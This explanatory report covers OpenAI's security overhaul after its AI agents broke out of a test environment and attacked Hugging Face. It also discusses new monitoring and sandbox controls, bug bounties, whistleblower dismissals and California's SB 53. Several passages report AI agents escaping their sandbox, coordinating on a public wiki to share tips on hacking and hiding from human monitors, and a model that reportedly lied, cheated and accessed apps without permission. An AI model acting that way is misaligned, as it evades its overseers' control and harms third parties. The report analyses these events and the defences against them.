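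### The August 2026 changes to research systems

OpenAI first responded to the July attack by halting research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then examined each kind of work before allowing it to resume, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that on 7 August the company announced a pause in internal work on Astra, a model it was preparing for release, until stricter controls were ready. Early tests suggested that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for tracking and preparing for dangerous abilities.

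The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, while researchers used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and test the safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) noted the next day that the company had not said when the large run would resume. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which appears among the latest models on its *Security* news page, so the pause on Astra ended.

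Several of the technical changes address the route the agents took in July. Model-written code must now run in a stronger sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. OpenAI removed shared services that might contain flaws after learning that the agents had escaped through one. It also reduced standing privileges, the permissions an account holds even when it doesn't need them.

The new network design is meant to stop an agent from reaching the internet even if it compromises one workload or one supporting service. Suppose an agent has a one in 20 chance of getting through each of two barriers. If the barriers fail independently, it gets through both one time in 400. If the same software flaw opens both, the chance stays at one in 20. The July agents were good at finding such flaws, so the barriers' independence matters more than their number.

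### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's new monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to slower, more powerful automated investigators, which examine what the model did and, where available, its written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. When an alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages safety, security and research staff. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

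An agent could therefore keep running for about an hour after it first raises suspicion. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes only the half hour that staff have to respond. In OpenAI's description, people decide whether to pause the agent, although eWeek's statement that the flagged process is "immediately halted" suggests that the pause is automatic.

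On 19 July this rule would have saved about five hours, because responders took five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping the tests. It is less clear that the rule would have helped with the alert of 27 June, which Axios counts among the warning signs that OpenAI missed, because staff investigated it and let the test continue. Under the new rule they would have to show that the alarm was false, rather than wait for proof that it was serious. That is an improvement, though a responder could still dismiss an alert too quickly because hacking is expected in a hacking test.

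OpenAI requires this monitoring when it trains or evaluates models with tools, if they are at least as capable as its Sol models. For Astra, the monitoring covers all use with tools. The requirement doesn't apply to weaker models, and OpenAI could fail to apply it to a strong model whose abilities it had underestimated.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing as running it. Monitoring therefore uses about a sixth of the combined total (20 units of every 120), and a smaller share of a whole cluster if some of the cluster's work needs no monitoring. eWeek overstates this by comparing it to giving up a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. A company spokesperson told The Register that OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers directly.

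This is the best evidence that management was willing to slow research to improve security. In the spring, executives had told two employees that testing had to move as fast as possible, but OpenAI later wrote that the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI accepted the delays only after its agents had attacked another company, and it is the only source for their size.

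It is also uncertain whether the rules will last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023. eWeek argued that the new version would be the bigger test because it would show whether the emergency safeguards had become permanent requirements.

### Sottiaux and the quarter of engineers

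Thibault Sottiaux, the product executive now in charge of securing OpenAI's internal systems, moved a quarter of the company's "production engineers" to security work in August 2026, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. EconoTimes, summarising OpenAI's announcement of 2 November, reports that 25 per cent of the company's "product engineers" took part in its previous security sprint, a short, concentrated effort to find and fix weaknesses.

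"Product" is probably right, because Sottiaux oversees the people who build products, while a production engineer usually keeps live systems running. EconoTimes was also working from the company's own statement. The difference between a sprint and a reassignment matters more. An engineer who takes part in a sprint may return to ordinary work after a week or two, but the reassignment Reuters' source described could be permanent. Neither account says how many engineers were involved or how long they stayed.

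OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes an internal "code red" that brought together more than 250 people from the company's security, research and product-building teams. If this was the August effort, they made up about one in 18 of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees. Even if all of them were product engineers and made up a quarter of that group, the company would have had only about 1,000 product engineers.

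### What the sprint found

The sprint covered more than 100 service areas, and OpenAI told staff that it "takes precedence over everything except critical business operations". Staff first inventoried the company's systems and gathered existing reports of flaws into one list, while other teams started the most pressing repairs. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day.

This number is a success, as OpenAI presents it, but it also supports the employees' complaint. If staff could close 53 serious issues in a day once management made security the priority, some had probably stayed open because nobody had been told to fix them, not because they were difficult. However, OpenAI does not separate new findings from old ones, and AI models may have discovered many of the issues only that morning. In that case, the number is weaker evidence of earlier neglect.

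The company then turned the sprint into a continuing operation that it calls the Defense Factory. AI agents search for flaws, try to exploit them in a copy of the system, find the team responsible and write a repair. People review the important changes. OpenAI reports these results:

- Agents identified 37 per cent of findings as duplicates of others.
- Teams accepted 90.6 per cent of the issues that agents assigned to them, so roughly one in 11 went to a team that did not accept it.
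- Agents reproduced 19.5 per cent of findings on running software. The remaining findings were not necessarily false, because a test can also fail when the copy of the system lacks a component.
- After these tests, the false-positive rate was 0.81 per cent.
- OpenAI later withdrew 0.53 per cent of the fixes.

These rates are given without totals, so they show how efficiently the process runs but not how secure OpenAI has become. A low rate of withdrawn fixes means that repairs seldom broke anything, though they may still have failed to keep an attacker out.

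OpenAI also found that some fixes engineers had merged into the code were not yet running on all its machines. An attacker can keep using a flaw until the fix reaches the machine under attack. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* includes a chart of serious findings that staff had marked as finished, with a note that a completed entry doesn't prove that anyone deployed the fix and independently verified it.

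### The November programme

On 2 November 2026, the day before the Reuters report, OpenAI announced plans for another sprint with Cathedral Systems, an outside security firm. Cathedral's researchers will work with OpenAI's staff and use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in the company's defences. Gavin Kliger, Cathedral's chief executive, praised OpenAI for "setting an important example", but he isn't an independent judge of the project because he is a partner in it. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI gave no starting date.

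There is no direct evidence of whether OpenAI timed the new sprint to pre-empt the Reuters story. The company may have known the story was coming, since reporters normally ask for comment before they publish. But a new sprint was also a natural next step after the Defense Factory and the August sprint.

EconoTimes reported that OpenAI would raise rewards for critical flaws more than fourfold. A separate OpenAI post gave the amounts and the date. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT or Codex can now earn a basic reward of up to $30,000. The basic maximum for exceptional findings has been $100,000 since March 2025, but bonuses can now bring the total to $172,000.

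The new reward ranges applied immediately to reports awaiting a decision, and OpenAI promised to make up the difference for anyone it had paid less in the previous 30 days. It pays more for reports that include a reliable demonstration of the flaw. Researchers had complained to The New York Times that OpenAI initially disregarded their reports, and this could help because a working demonstration is harder to dismiss. But higher rewards will also attract more reports, and if OpenAI has too few people to read them, serious ones may wait longer.

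OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* describes a separate programme that pays for reports of flaws specific to AI, such as hidden text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak private information. Such an attack must work at least half the time to qualify. This threshold excludes flukes, but attackers can try more than once, and an attack that works one time in five has about an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

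On 6 November OpenAI announced that Hacktron would test the connections between OpenAI's systems and other companies' services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). The choice is sensible because Hacktron's own break-in had started from another company's forum software.

### Brockman's turn towards cybersecurity

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argues publicly in *The Defender's Window* that every company's neglected old software hides serious flaws, and that defenders must find them before attackers do. He cites the July attack as proof that agents can link several weaknesses into one break-in. He writes that OpenAI at first gave only trusted defenders access to its models' hacking abilities, but that other companies have since released models with such abilities for anyone to download.

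In November The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* described this as a change in the company's direction. It also reported that in August Brockman had told Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, that her time at OpenAI was coming to an end. That suggests he had wide authority, consistent with the earlier report that he was getting more involved throughout the company, but it doesn't show which security measures he ordered.

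Much of the new activity is about protecting other organisations. At least three of the nine posts listed on OpenAI's *Security* page from 4 August to 30 September 2026 are about giving outside defenders access to its models. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* introduced a plan to strengthen cyber defence more widely. The company has also pledged $1 billion in subsidies over six months to help frontline defenders obtain and use its AI, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI与Cathedral Systems达成网络安全合作*.

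None of that money should count as spending on OpenAI's own security. A subsidy for using OpenAI's products costs the company less than its face value and may win it customers. The work could still help OpenAI indirectly, because a model that finds flaws in a bank's software can find them in OpenAI's too.

### Outside checks, and what would show that the measures work

OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, to help confirm what the agents had done inside OpenAI's network and Hugging Face's during the July attack, and how they had affected others. According to OpenAI's technical report, CrowdStrike also helped identify changes to technology, policies and procedures. CrowdStrike's work is known mainly from OpenAI's description, whereas METR and Redwood Research published their own findings on the models' behaviour.

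An investigation of one attack is also narrower than an audit of the company. It can establish how the agents escaped without examining who can read the main code repository or copy the model weights. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes earlier work with American and British government bodies on the secure deployment of AI, not on employees' access to research.

The most useful evidence on the employees' oldest complaint would be how many people and agents could open the main repository, the separate sensitive repositories and the stored model weights in 2022, and how many can now. OpenAI could report those figures, and an outside auditor could check them without publishing anything that would help a thief.

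Enough break-in tests would show whether the controls hold. Three failed attempts would prove very little, because an attacker with a 10 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt would fail three times in a row 73 per cent of the time. Thirty attempts would still all fail about 4 per cent of the time.

The sprint with Cathedral could also give an estimate of how many flaws remain, if both teams searched the same system separately. Suppose OpenAI's staff found 40 flaws and Cathedral found 30, with 12 on both lists. Cathedral would have found 12 of OpenAI's 40, or 30 per cent. If it found the same share of all flaws, there would be about 100 in total. The two teams would know of 58 between them, leaving about 42 undiscovered. The real number undiscovered would probably be higher, since both teams would tend to find the easy flaws and would be using OpenAI's models, which may miss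 the same things.

Assessing the 30-minute rule requires a different kind of record, one that shows when each serious alert arrived, how long staff took to judge it, whether they paused the work, and whether the pause delayed a release. Alerts that arrived shortly before a launch would be the most informative.

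## What happened to employees who raised concerns?

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, after he took his security memo to the board, and dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026. Both times the company accused the employees of mishandling information, and the employees said that was not the real reason. No report describes any punishment of the two employees who emailed executives in 2026 about poor monitoring, but by their account the emails changed nothing.

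### Managers and the hotline

Warning a manager seems to have been the safest option. Aschenbrenner got into trouble only when he went above his managers. But a manager could reject a warning without anyone outside the company hearing of it. On 31 August 2026, OpenAI answered a letter from Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, without mentioning the two employees' emails, according to lawmakers cited in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The emails became public through the press four weeks later.

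Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* mentioned in June 2024 that OpenAI had also created a hotline for anonymous concerns. Anonymity offers less protection when few people know about a problem. If only three engineers know of a flaw, their manager can guess who reported it. Aschenbrenner and the two employees who sent the emails all say they used other routes, so it's hard to tell whether the hotline has ever worked for a security warning.

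### The board and Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI reportedly dismissed Aschenbrenner for leaking, according to Platformer. He told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that the alleged leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after removing what he thought was sensitive. He said that colleagues often did the same, and that the company had told him the security memo was why it was dismissing him instead of giving him a warning. The New York Times reported that he considered the dismissal "politically motivated", according to Cyber Daily.

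OpenAI denied any such motive. Its spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, said of his concerns that "this did not lead to his separation".

Both sides agree that he raised concerns, and he doesn't deny sharing the document. They disagree about whether OpenAI would have fired him if he hadn't written the memo. He already had a formal warning for taking it to the board, so managers may have treated sharing the document as a second offence. In that case, sharing the document would have triggered his dismissal and the memo would have made the penalty heavier, which fits his account and contradicts Bourgeois's. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar documents but had never gone to the board.

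### Exit agreements and the right to warn

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Vox, which broke the story that month, reported that people who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which was often most of their wealth. Sam Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then dropped the promise from its exit papers and released most former employees from it.

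Altman's assurance doesn't show that the agreements were harmless, because a threat can deter people even if no one carries it out. The agreements mattered less to employees who stayed, because they could still complain internally.

Ordinary confidentiality duties still applied after the change. A former engineer could now call OpenAI's security poor but might still break a contract by explaining how to get past it. On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter about this problem. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to punish employees who go public after other routes have failed.

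Platformer noted that the letter came with few specific allegations. One organiser, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave The New York Times a single concrete complaint, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. The signatories may have given little detail because of their confidentiality duties, or because they had nothing more serious to report. Outsiders can't tell which, and that uncertainty was a good argument for the protected route the signatories wanted.

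In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive SEC rewards for tips. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing such tips. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. The complaint concerned employees' freedom to contact a regulator, not OpenAI's access controls.

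### The press and the German wiki

OpenAI responded publicly fastest when employees spoke to reporters. It confirmed its agents' takeover of a German wiki only after Reuters reported it on 4 September 2026. Reuters cited employees who said executives had pressured them to keep quiet.

*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes what happened on DseWiki, a largely dormant programming wiki that anyone could edit. According to the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, agents used it as a message board for about two months. They made more than 15,000 edits and shared tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI web addresses looked at the site, which supports the employees' claim that people at the company knew.

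It doesn't show that anyone pressed them to stay silent, and OpenAI has denied only that its lawyers did so. "Pressure" could also mean a threat, or a reminder not to discuss an investigation before it was finished, which would be routine at most companies.

OpenAI argued that the AI industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents, but it did send a report about the wiki to the European Commission. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within two. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so OpenAI may have sent it only after the Reuters story. Pat Ryan, another congressman, said OpenAI had refused to tell him and Casar whether it knew of cases similar to the Hugging Face attack. No US law required OpenAI to disclose such cases.

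David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned before criticising the company in The Atlantic, mainly over safety. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), relying on TechCrunch, quotes him as writing that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. By resigning, Robinson gave up the chance to fix problems from inside the company.

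### Outside evaluators and the three researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, one of the outside groups OpenAI had asked to study the attack. Wang managed a safety programme.

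OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, but it has not published details. The researchers describe three different explanations:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He answers that talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He denies sharing company secrets.
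- Wang says the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. In their joint letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, explain that she had been using the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove her access. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, they write, she told the executive within minutes.

Wang's account is the easiest to check, because her request to IT and her message to the executive should both have left records. Korbak's is harder to check, because the letter says he followed the policies of the time but also says OpenAI was still developing those policies during the investigation. If so, they may not have clearly prohibited or permitted what he did.

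The leak may have led to a 1 September article in The Information about how hard OpenAI's Astra model was to monitor. The three deny being its source and write that the article undermined their attempt to get AI companies to agree on limits for models that people can't monitor.

Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood Research. Redwood was the other group studying the attack, so the researchers had good reasons to talk to its staff. But once the messages are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can show whether they contained secrets.

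OpenAI told NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that each of the three fired safety researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a similar public denial. The company also said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, which included keeping outside auditors inside OpenAI.

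Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, sees a contradiction between that promise and firing people for sharing information with evaluators. The article is an opinion piece by supporters of AI whistleblowers, and it assumes that the sharing was the real reason for the firings. Twenty House Democrats led by Casar were slightly more cautious, calling the three "apparent whistleblowers". On 29 October they asked Altman to promise not to fire employees for sharing safety information.

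Aschenbrenner's case looks similar, since he too lost his job over what he considered normal contact with outside researchers. Two such cases make it somewhat more likely that the stated reasons were a pretext. But safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most engineers do, so even a fair rule about confidential information would affect them more often.

The dismissals could discourage warnings, whatever OpenAI intended. An employee who hears that three colleagues were dismissed, and can't see the evidence against them, may decide to say less to outsiders and perhaps to managers too. The three say their former colleagues are already afraid to speak.

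### How stronger security can make warning harder

Earlier in 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's security staff were using a custom version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. Staff gave it a published news article, and it searched internal documents and messages to find where the article's information appeared and who could have seen it. Neither Forlini nor NPR connects this tool with the three dismissals.

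Such a search works better when fewer employees can open each document. Suppose an article draws on three documents, each open to a tenth of OpenAI's 4,500 employees, and that the three groups of readers are unrelated. Only four or five people could open all three. If every employee could open everything, there would be 4,500 suspects. The loose access that employees complained about to Reuters therefore made anyone who talked to a reporter somewhat harder to identify, and fixing it would remove that protection.

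Tighter access also leaves fewer people able to notice a flaw. For example, an engineer who can't open another team's storage can't see that its permissions are wrong.

None of this justifies weak security. A tool that traces a whistleblower can also trace someone selling research to a foreign government, and the company may not know which one it is looking for until it finds them. But OpenAI could exclude hotline reports and contacts with regulators from leak searches, and tell employees in writing what they may discuss with evaluators. The three researchers asked for written rules of that kind.

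### When employees got their way

OpenAI employees have sometimes had great influence, especially when many act together. In November 2023, the vast majority threatened to quit unless Altman returned as chief executive, and he was back within days. They also had a financial reason to want him back, according to Platformer, because their equity was worth far more if the company stayed on its commercial course.

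A dispute in 2026 involved Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. He and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a Semafor article that draws on internal Slack messages, begins on 1 June, when Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave staff a preview of a blog post about AI policy and politics. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) cites a New York Times report of 30 September that Brockman would not keep the promise. Yildirim attributes his decision to an "intense backlash" but does not limit it to employees.

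This is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders sometimes listen to staff, but it is little guide to how they respond to security warnings. Dropping a donation saved Brockman money and didn't delay a model. Better monitoring of tests would have used computing power and engineers' time just when executives wanted to release models.

A closer comparison is Pacing the Frontier, a July 2026 petition to slow development of the most advanced AI. The three researchers count 394 OpenAI employees among its signatories, about one in 11 of the company's staff. OpenAI paused some training that summer, but the attack on Hugging Face would have been reason enough without the petition.

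### Would California's law protect an employee who reports weak access controls?

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. Since 1 January 2026, the law has protected some employees of leading AI developers who raise concerns, but it came too late to protect Aschenbrenner.

The whistleblower section covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. A security engineer who guards model weights has a good claim to be one of them, but an engineer who builds ChatGPT features probably doesn't.

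For the law to protect her, she must also report to California's attorney general, federal authorities, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Reporters and outside evaluators such as METR are not on that list. A director might count as someone with authority over her, though the law doesn't name the board.

Finally, she needs reasonable cause to believe either that OpenAI's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that OpenAI has broken SB 53's rules. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and is of a listed kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A rival reading OpenAI's code wouldn't meet this definition. SB 53's rules require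 large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which must cover how they protect the weights of unreleased models from theft.

| What she does | Would SB 53 protect her? |
|---|---|
| As a product engineer, tells her manager that most staff can read the main code repository | Probably not, because of her job and because code alone poses no catastrophic risk |
| As a security engineer, tells her manager that hundreds of people can copy unreleased weights, against the published framework | Probably |
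| As the same security engineer, tells a reporter or METR instead | No |

The complaint about code that Reuters described is closest to the first row. An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, might help where SB 53 doesn't, because it protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a supervisor or a government agency. Letting too many engineers read source code usually breaks no law. But California requires companies to take reasonable care of personal information, so a warning about poorly protected ChatGPT logs would have a better chance of being protected.

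If OpenAI dismissed an engineer covered by SB 53, she would have to show that her report contributed to the decision. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A test like this would have suited Aschenbrenner's dispute with OpenAI, because they disagree about whether his security warning contributed to his dismissal.

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal channel where covered employees can report problems anonymously. Developers must give the person who made the report monthly updates and share reports with officers and directors at least every quarter, which makes it harder for a board to claim later that it wasn't told.

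## Did competing with Google and Anthropic come before security?

OpenAI's executives put speed ahead of a security measure at least once, when they told two employees who were worried about monitoring that tests had to move quickly so models could be released on time. It is less certain that the executives were thinking of Google or Anthropic. Both rivals have also had security failures, and the evidence points more to a pressure common to the industry than to a priority specific to OpenAI.

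### How to test the claim

Reuters' sources described what some employees thought management cared about. Nobody can observe that directly, but decisions are easier to check. The claim can be tested if it means OpenAI's executives rejected or postponed security measures that would have delayed a model or slowed research, and did so because a rival was close.

Executives could have chosen speed for a reason other than competition, such as demand. Windows Central, a technology news site, quoted a person familiar with the testing of OpenAI's o3 model shortly before its launch in 2025. The person said that OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology was less important, and that "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". The person was describing safety testing, not security. Demand is also hard to separate from competition, because customers who have to wait for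 o3 can go to a competitor.

An email in which an executive rejected a security control and mentioned a rival's launch date would strongly support the claim that competition came before security. So would records showing that security projects stopped before each release and resumed afterwards. The claim would be weaker if executives had delayed a release for security while a rival was ahead, or had rejected controls for technical reasons that security engineers found convincing.

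The executives' answer to the two employees comes close to the first kind of support, but it mentioned release dates, and the published account doesn't show that it mentioned a rival. Business Standard reports that employees and independent researchers told The New York Times the exchange was part of a pattern of not prioritising security that extended to parts of the company uninvolved in testing models.

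### What security costs a research lab

Extra security controls take engineers' time, slow the work and could complicate a share offering, according to EconoTimes's summary of the Reuters report. They also reduce the openness that helps a lab recruit.

Engineers who spend a month separating sensitive code from the rest aren't building products that month. The company notices the lost product work immediately, but a prevented theft is hard to see and even harder to credit to anyone.

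Recruitment makes rivals relevant to OpenAI's decision about whether to close off its projects, even when no launch is at stake. A researcher with offers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may prefer the lab where she can read the most interesting work, so OpenAI could lose her if it closed off its projects and the other two did not.

A planned share offering gives management reasons for and against stricter security controls. Such controls raise costs and may delay a launch past the date when the company wants to show investors its growth. But a company that sells shares must tell buyers about its serious risks, and a break-in just before the sale would be much harder to explain than a late product.

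The slowdown in research comes mostly from many short delays. According to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, which draws on a Financial Times report, OpenAI has introduced "information tenting", which limits who can see sensitive algorithms and where employees can discuss projects.

Suppose a team of eight researchers works under such a rule, and each of them needs to look at another project's code or notes three times a week. With open access, this takes a few minutes. Under the rule, they have to ask the project's owner, who takes half a day to reply. If they do other work while they wait but still lose two hours per request, the team loses 8 × 3 × 2 = 48 hours out of 320 a week, or 15 per cent. A project that would have taken six months takes about seven.

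Some waits would be much worse. If a training run fails because of a bug in another team's data-loading code, a researcher with open access can read the code and perhaps find the bug in an afternoon. Under tenting, she has to describe the problem to someone who may not be allowed to know what she is working on.

The company can avoid most of this delay if it chooses carefully what to restrict. Suppose four-fifths of the requests are for shared tools that contain no secrets. If the company opens those tools to everyone, the team loses fewer than 10 hours a week, and the six-month project finishes about six days late. But somebody has to sort the code first, and the engineers who know it well enough are the ones the company most wants working on the next model. A company in a hurry may therefore never find time to sort the code and leave all of it open.

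### The case that speed came first

Will DePue, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2026. He wrote on X that because competition is so tense, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", and that moving fast matters more to them than being secure, "even from our greatest national adversaries", AsiaOne reports.

DePue was writing about AI leaders generally. He presumably formed his view partly at OpenAI, but he doesn't mention the company or any particular decision in the lines Reuters quotes. His statement is better evidence of how a recent insider understood the industry's incentives than of what OpenAI's executives did.

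The claim is fairly strong as an argument about incentives. When a model is late, the company loses customers and everyone can see why. A theft may never happen or never be discovered, and much of the harm from a security failure falls on others, as it did on Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents broke in, and as it would on the United States if a foreign government got the technology. An executive at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic who counts only the company's own losses will buy less security than the public would want, without being careless or mistaken.

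David Robinson, who had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, criticised its working method more than its competition with other companies. In his October 2026 essay, he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", an approach it calls iterative deployment, in which it looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. Robinson argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the models become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one human error can't cause a disaster. He had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aeroplanes fly safely or running a reactor.

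Robinson was writing mainly about safety, though the Hugging Face attack was one of his examples. His argument also applies to security when a failure can't be undone. Trial and error works much better for a flaw in ChatGPT, which OpenAI can fix after someone reports it, than for the theft of a model's weights, because OpenAI can't recall a stolen copy.

Habit is another possible explanation in Robinson's account. A company that grew by releasing things and fixing them later may keep doing so even without competitors. Robinson thought the remedy had to come partly from outside, through stronger incentives for safety, which suggests that he didn't expect managers to change course on their own.

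Earlier complaints about safety were similar. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, told Sam Altman in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety" and spend more on guarding against AI's risks. Kokotajlo said Altman claimed to agree but little changed, according to a 2024 New York Times article reprinted in the NZ Herald. He also said that a joint board with Microsoft, which was supposed to review new models for major risks, rarely seemed to slow anything down. In June 2024, about two months after he quit, he described the company as "recklessly racing" to be first to build AI that can do anything a human can. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

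The clearest evidence about competition with a named rival is from August 2026, when a source told Axios that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was building a leadership team he hoped would take the company past Anthropic in sales to businesses. Beating Anthropic was an important goal for him, but it did not stop management from committing substantial resources to security once it was alarmed. In the same month, OpenAI assigned a quarter of a group of its engineers to security and paused a large training run.

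### The case that management judged the risk differently

An executive can refuse a security measure without ranking security below speed, because he may think the threat is unlikely. Suppose a control would delay a model by two weeks but halve the chance of a serious theft that would set the company back by the equivalent of 12 months' work. An executive who puts the chance of theft at 2 per cent expects the control to save 0.01 × 12 = 0.12 months, or less than four days, and refuses it. An engineer with the same priorities who puts the chance at 30 per cent expects it to save 0.15 × 12 = 1.8 months, and thinks the refusal is reckless.

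Brockman's explanation of the July attack fits this. He said OpenAI had underestimated its models' skill at hacking, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. If he is right, executives may have thought weak monitoring was a small risk. This defence also suits him, since a misjudgement is easier to admit than a decision to gamble. The two employees had told executives about the monitoring, so executives had at least some of the information that would have corrected the misjudgement.

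Such an error can be expensive. Since the attack, OpenAI has been reviewing 50 petabytes of records for signs of other unintended activity by its agents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, Bot Mutiny reports. That is about $15 million a month, not counting the research it paused.

OpenAI's growth made security harder regardless of management's priorities. Its staff had tripled in about a year, and each new employee needed accounts, devices and permissions that someone had to set up and check. OODA Loop, a security news site, quotes a person close to OpenAI's security team who said the company had been "aggressively" expanding its security staff and practices. However, management also chose how fast to grow, so it still bears some responsibility for the difficulty.

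That expansion followed OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek, a rival Chinese AI company, had improperly copied its models through distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek did not comment. The same person said the episode "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous". Competition can therefore give a company an incentive to strengthen security as well as to neglect it. The incentive to strengthen it may be greatest when a weakness helps a rival, and much smaller when the likely victim is somebody else, as it was in July.

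Brockman also treated other companies' releases as a reason to hurry with defence, so their launch dates became deadlines for OpenAI's security staff to fix flaws. In August 2026 he warned that a model due at the end of the month would probably make the threat from hackers much worse. He linked to GLM-5.3, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu that anyone would be able to download, according to The Next Web.

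### Delayed and cancelled releases

The best evidence that OpenAI would accept delays is that it held back two models in 2026. In August it postponed Astra because it feared hackers could use the model to overwhelm defenders, according to *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*, a Washington Post article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

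OpenAI delayed Astra by some weeks to add safeguards, but soon returned to releasing models quickly. It launched Astra in September and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, later that month. Gangwar (2026) calls this pace "breakneck" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps without*.

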